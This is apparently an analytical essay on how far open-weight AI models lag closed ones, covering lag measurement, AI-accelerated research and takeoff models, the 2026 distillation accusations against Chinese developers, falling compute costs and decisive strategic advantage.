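The gap would take four months after the acceleration to reach 23 points. It would be 9 points after one month and 14 after two. During those four months, open-weight models would improve at the old rate, because their developers would still be catching up with systems from before the acceleration. After that, open-weight progress would speed up too.

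All this assumes that the delay stays the same. Open-weight developers might instead keep improving at their old rate, perhaps because they had no access to the AI systems that were speeding up research elsewhere. The lag helps to tell these cases apart:

| Change | Gap a year later | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| Closed models improve five times as fast, and the delay stays the same | 23 points | 4 months |
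| Closed models improve at the same rate, but copying takes twice as long | 9.3 points | 8 months |
| Closed models improve five times as fast, and open models keep their old pace | 61 points | 10 months |

If the gap grows while the lag stays constant, closed models are probably improving faster than before. A longer lag suggests that copying has become harder, for example because open-weight developers can't rent enough chips or because closed developers now protect their methods better. If the gap and the lag both grow, one has to look at the closed models' own scores to tell whether they have also sped up.

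A single release is poor evidence about the speed of takeoff. An ordinary new leader adds about two points to the gap on the day it comes out, and the next good open-weight model reverses some of that. If closed models doubled their pace, the gap would eventually grow by 4.7 points, but three ordinary releases could add more than that if no open-weight model came out in between. Forecasters therefore need to average the gap over several months, using the same version of an index throughout.

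The gap also adds little to what the closed models' scores already show. If open-weight models trail by a constant delay, the gap grows only when the closed models' scores are rising faster than before, which is visible on a chart of those scores alone. Comparing the two groups mainly shows whether copying has kept up. Neither method would detect an acceleration in unreleased models.

### What the scores show so far

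Epoch estimates that closed models have improved about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. If open-weight models stayed three months behind, the gap should have widened from 2 points to almost 4. Epoch's published averages don't show whether it did, because the first one covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes both the slower and the faster period.

The later change is easier to interpret because the longer lag accounts for all of it. Epoch's average gap was one point larger in early 2026 than in that first period, but its average lag was also a month longer, and at 14 points a year an extra month adds 1.2 points. The longer lag may itself only reflect Epoch's change of method.

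The closed models' own scores don't show a second acceleration either, since new record-holders up to April 2026 stayed close to the trend. In a takeoff driven by AI research, yearly progress would grow, perhaps from 14 points to 25 and then 50. The main exception is hacking, which AISI found to be advancing unusually fast from April 2026.

AI doing AI research probably didn't cause the acceleration of 2024, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not yet established that AI made engineers faster. One influential study found that it slowed them down.

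Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. A smaller speedup would be hard to detect from outside. If closed models improved one and a half times as fast, a four-month delay would put open-weight models 7 points behind instead of 4.7, but a single ordinary release can make the same 2.3-point difference.

### How much AI helps with AI research

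AI companies use AI much more than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff once wrote code by hand, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the daily cost of its median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

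These figures measure how much researchers use AI, which may grow much faster than what they discover. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not mean they made eight times as much progress. A more relevant result, also from Anthropic, is that when deciding what to do next in a research project, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

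METR tested agents on a complete research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. Six AI models started from a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. By METR's estimate, people could have gained about 4% for the same money.

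*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. An agent's first few improvements may therefore come quickly and be weak evidence of how far it can go. The contest may also understate what agents can do elsewhere, because people had already made so many of the available improvements there.

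Cunningham and colleagues asked how much help would be enough. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay constant. In their model, a better AI makes research more productive, the research produces better training methods, and those methods produce a better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if

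return to research × gain in research per ECI point × ECI points from better methods > 1

The return to research is how fast training methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. The paper assumes that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term, it estimates that multiplying training computation by about 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points, and assumes that an equally large improvement in methods adds as much. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

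Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

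But the 15% threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs:

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Training methods improve tenfold a year | 7% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% |
| The same increase in computation adds 4 ECI points | 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. At that rate, a gain of 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The last row uses the Llama results that Ho and colleagues relied on for effective compute. Its figure may be better, because the 6.5 points come from comparing models of different ages, and newer models tend to have better methods as well as more computation.

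The 9% average also hides any recent change. If the last five of the 16 points had raised productivity from twofold to fourfold, each would have added 15%. The paper predicts that the effect will grow as models improve. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasts vary just as widely. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without the faster growth in effective compute, because an AI might replace human researchers and still face the same shortage of chips.

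### Could software improve without more chips?

In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, modelled what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software further.

The key parameter is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. It corresponds closely to the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If software alone determines how much research the chips can do, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

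| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is exactly on the dividing line, so even a small error would change the outcome.

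Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an acceleration would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. With a four-month delay, open-weight models would be at least 14 points behind at three times today's pace and 47 points behind at ten times. Davidson's earlier forecast, which modelled the growth of computation, also predicted a fast takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

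The main objection to Forethought's model is that research needs chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Epoch estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company could test no more of them than before, progress would speed up far less than tenfold. The gain would come from choosing better experiments, and nobody knows how large it could be. One attempt to measure how far researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive.

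Better methods may also need more training computation before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(methods, computation) × computation

With computation fixed at 100, improving methods from 50 to 100 would double capability, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 would do nothing. Studies of past progress have found that new methods help large training runs more than small ones, which supports the objection. But developers may have found such methods because they were planning ever larger runs. If they could no longer get more chips, they might look for methods that worked well with the chips they had.

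The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022, so the limit keeps rising. But that growth has already helped produce the current trend of 14 points a year. If the supply of chips limits how fast AI research can go, this growth is no reason to expect the trend to accelerate.

AI could also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would be only twice as efficient. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, this would add about 4.5 ECI points. The gap between closed and open-weight models would widen by that much, then return to its earlier size once open-weight developers copied the improvement. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the gap would keep growing even after they copied the first improvement.

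## Do leads over open-weight models last?

Closed models have stayed ahead of open-weight models since at least 2023, but open-weight developers usually match any given closed model within a year. By then, closed developers have released better ones. How long closed developers as a group can stay ahead depends on how quickly others can copy them and how much they can keep to themselves.

### Copying methods and hiring staff

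When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, rivals learned that training a model to reason at length worked. Within months, several companies had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less computation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic may have reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though this is hearsay.

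An example from biology gives a better idea of how good such copies are. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew its broad design, but not how DeepMind had trained it, built a rival called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and probably used about half the computation.

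Methods also spread when people change jobs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, thought this had become the main way methods spread, because the leading developers had stopped publishing them. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

Hiring doesn't clearly help the followers, though. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. The followers may gain more from each other than from hiring. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, contrasts Chinese developers, who openly build on one another's work, with Silicon Valley, where secrets leak in evening conversations between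 friends.

A developer who understood a closed model's new method on the day the model came out would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the closed model's developer would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, also use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs. They could avoid most of that experimentation if they could copy what works. Stealing a model's weights would be quicker, because the thief would already have the finished model.

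### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation copies a stronger model's abilities without copying the methods used to build it. A developer sends the stronger model many problems, collects its answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest.

It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to pass on the reasoning of its R1 model to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The results depended on the size of the model that received the training:

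| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The limit matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The evidence is thin, and the savings vary enormously from test to test. A distilled model may also do well on a particular set of benchmarks and worse on everything else.

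Distillation mainly helps a model catch up, because a model trained only on another's answers has no obvious way to surpass it. The newest training methods also rely less on such answers, since developers now let a model attempt tasks and reward it when it succeeds. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less than it did.

### The accusations of 2026

American companies say Chinese developers have distilled their models on a huge scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI complained to a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. ClawBeat's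 *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign.

If exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, the campaigns that Anthropic described in February would have yielded 160 billion tokens, 40 times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, they would have yielded 16 billion, still four times what DeepSeek used.

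The American government backed the companies in a joint advisory in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six developers and described distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model because it leaves out the cost of the data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

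The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. China's government has since rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if America uses them to hold back Chinese AI (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, after Anthropic had accused Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

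Western critics add that American developers trained their models on other people's books and articles without permission. The American company Thinking Machines also reportedly used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate some of the early training data for its model Inkling.

These replies mostly concern whether distillation is fair. Its effect on the length of a lead depends on how much it improves the developers' models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusers haven't measured that. The number of exchanges shows how much data the developers collected, but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

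The dates suggest distillation can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot added Kimi K3.1 Pro to its apps 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi matched on Raschka's measure. That left little time to collect answers from Fable 5.1, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models, but then it would have had to make up the remaining difference by other means.

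### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

A lead also shrinks because training and running models both get cheaper. In 2017, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. Four years later it cost $5. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch, found that the price of running a model to achieve a given benchmark result falls by a factor of five to ten each year for the leading models.

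Researchers disagree much more about how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given capability is falling. A widely cited estimate, based on language models up to 2023, is threefold a year. Epoch's estimate, from a later period, is sixfold. An independent analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the results.

The higher figures come from measuring how quickly later models catch up. For each level on the Intelligence Index, the analyst found the model that had reached it with the least computation so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. This rate includes gains from distillation and from knowing that something is possible, while the threefold estimate leaves out everything developers do after the initial training on text. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how long a lead lasts, but it is very uncertain.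 Estimates for individual levels ran from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and newer models may look better than they are because their developers tuned them for the tests. The analyst's best guess was 20-fold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 200.

We can turn these rates into lags. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's computation, and both budgets grow fivefold a year. Then

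lag in years = ln(10) / ln(5 × yearly fall in computation needed)

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a tenth of the computation is enough | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The follower's lag is shorter than the time in the middle column because its own budget grows while it catches up.

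Epoch's stricter estimate of a six-month lag in early 2026 is consistent with a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, while the lag of about nine months on private tests is consistent with a rate of only about fourfold. Much of the disagreement about how fast capabilities get cheaper may therefore be disagreement about which tests to trust.

Capabilities also become available on cheaper hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. A Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of the time, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months before. It was slightly behind o1 on GPQA, at 71% against 75%. Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

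### Why a lead can outlast every capability in it

Falling costs might seem certain to wipe out a lead in the end. Pilz and colleagues explain why they need not. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on computation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time, so a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same sum also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spender as well.

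Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year, and a certain dangerous capability would cost $10 billion at today's efficiency. Each developer spends the same amount every year. The table shows what its budget is worth at today's efficiency:

| Year | Leader, $1 billion | Follower, $100 million | Small group, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 | **$10 billion** | $1 billion | $10 million |
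| 2 | $100 billion | **$10 billion** | $100 million |
| 4 | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | **$10 billion** |

Only the leader has the capability for the first year, and after four years even the small group has it. But the leader's advantage over the follower remains a factor of ten, and the leader reaches each new capability a year earlier.

The advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is worth almost nothing, and everyone else can catch up. But in a contest, a small advantage can remain valuable indefinitely. For example, a trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit.

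For governments, this means the companies that spend most will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and others will have them later. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time for defence, for example by letting the strongest models find and fix software flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. This won't work against every threat, since a model that is good at designing proteins may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

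The basic argument assumes that all developers benefit equally from better methods and can use only models they have trained themselves. But leaders gain an advantage when they keep their methods secret, and distillation and downloadable weights help other developers by letting them build on models they didn't train.

The record since 2023 fits the argument fairly well. Cloutier and colleagues divide it into three eras. In each, a closed developer made an advance and open-weight developers later caught up. Open-weight developers took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had set the standard for early chatbots. DeepSeek matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, the first model of the current era of agents, after 4.8 months. Catching up took about half as long each time, but each new era began with a new gap.

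Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the result of the second depends on which tests are used. On the private benchmark WeirdML, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that closed the gap in Cloutier and colleagues' comparison scored below o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open-weight model had matched the advance on that benchmark after 11 months.

### What could make leads last longer

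Money for computation is the most obvious cause of a lasting lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. Chinese developers have less computing capacity. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But a lead grows more slowly than the budget behind it. Assuming the 20-fold catch-up rate, a follower's lag would grow from 6 months to almost 8 if it had a twentieth of the leader's computation instead of a tenth.

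Training tasks give a shorter advantage. Developers now train models in practice environments, such as a simulated office or a software project with automatic grading. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, which followers buy later at a steep discount. He expects closed models to keep their lead longer in fields such as law, accounting and health care, because those fields have nothing comparable to the vast stock of public code that anyone can train on. Conversations with customers are another private source of data, but Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models.

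A company can also withhold its best model. Outsiders then can't distil it, and may not know what it can do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before selling a version to the public as Claude Fable 5. A company that waits gives up the customer income that pays for its next model. American agencies have suggested that companies could take less drastic steps by varying their answers to suspected distillers, limiting the reasoning shown, or quietly sending the requests to a weaker model.

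The lead over open-weight models could also grow if their developers stop publishing weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in 2024, but Meta has since kept its leading models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its models but not its best. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. These decisions matter because the gap depends on so few companies. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the next candidate for the baseline would have been Amazon Ergo, and the lag on 3 December 2026 could have been as long as 177 days instead of 93.

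AI-assisted research could have a larger effect than any of these, because it could widen the capability gap even if the computation gap stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. If open-weight models kept following at a constant delay, the gap would have grown by only two to four ECI points by then.

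### How long a lead would have to be

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks when a lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. To see how large leads tend to be, he compiled the years in which different countries first had certain military and space technologies. The gaps between the first two countries varied a great deal:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
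| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, early 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

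As with AI models, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was less advanced than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable design until 1955, three years after the United States.

Open-weight models lag closed models by about as long as the United States lagged the Soviet Union in launching a satellite. That is much shorter than the four years in which only the United States had the atomic bomb. Even that longer lead didn't let the United States dominate the world, because it had few bombs at first and using them to disarm the Soviet Union would have meant starting another war.

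AI is different because the leader might make much more progress during its lead. If takeoff lasted a few days, a company with a four-month lead would finish before anyone else had started, whereas over a twenty-year takeoff, a rival four months behind would always have nearly the same technology. Between these extremes, the size of the gap depends on how fast AI improves. For a four-month lead to cover as much progress as 49 months do today, AI would have to improve about twelve times as fast.

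The lead over open-weight models also overstates how far ahead any one company is. A company would need a long lead over its closest competitor to gain a decisive advantage, but Fable 5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Forecasts of when the gap will close

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

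Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, and the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two on coding, but fell slightly further behind on most other tests. The line for the index mainly reflected the improvement in coding.

The forecast also required open-weight models to improve implausibly fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same index and put the lag at 3.4 months on 17 June. For the lag to reach zero by 3 December, it had to shrink by 0.6 months every month, so open-weight models had to improve 1.6 times as fast as closed ones for half a year.

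Still, the line came closer than the 93 days suggest. Raschka used a different scale, and on the old Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leader in October, before changing the tests widened the gap. A forecast of when the gap will close should therefore specify which version of the index it uses.

Lambert predicted in February 2026 that the best open-weight models would most likely stay six to nine months behind closed models. The gap on general indexes was shorter than that by December, but the results on hacking and private tests fit his prediction.

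The forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be the sole leader of a major general ranking for at least 91 days of 2027. It put the chance that an open-weight model leads at all that year at 35% to 45%. An open-weight model that reached first place would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of being the sole leader for at least 91 days.

That seems too high. Since GPT-4 lost first place on the ECI, only o1 has held it for more than three months. Open-weight models could accumulate time in first place over several shorter periods, and the leader might change less often on some other ranking. But each day of a tie counts as only half a day, and closed developers would have a strong reason to respond quickly by releasing a model they had been holding back.
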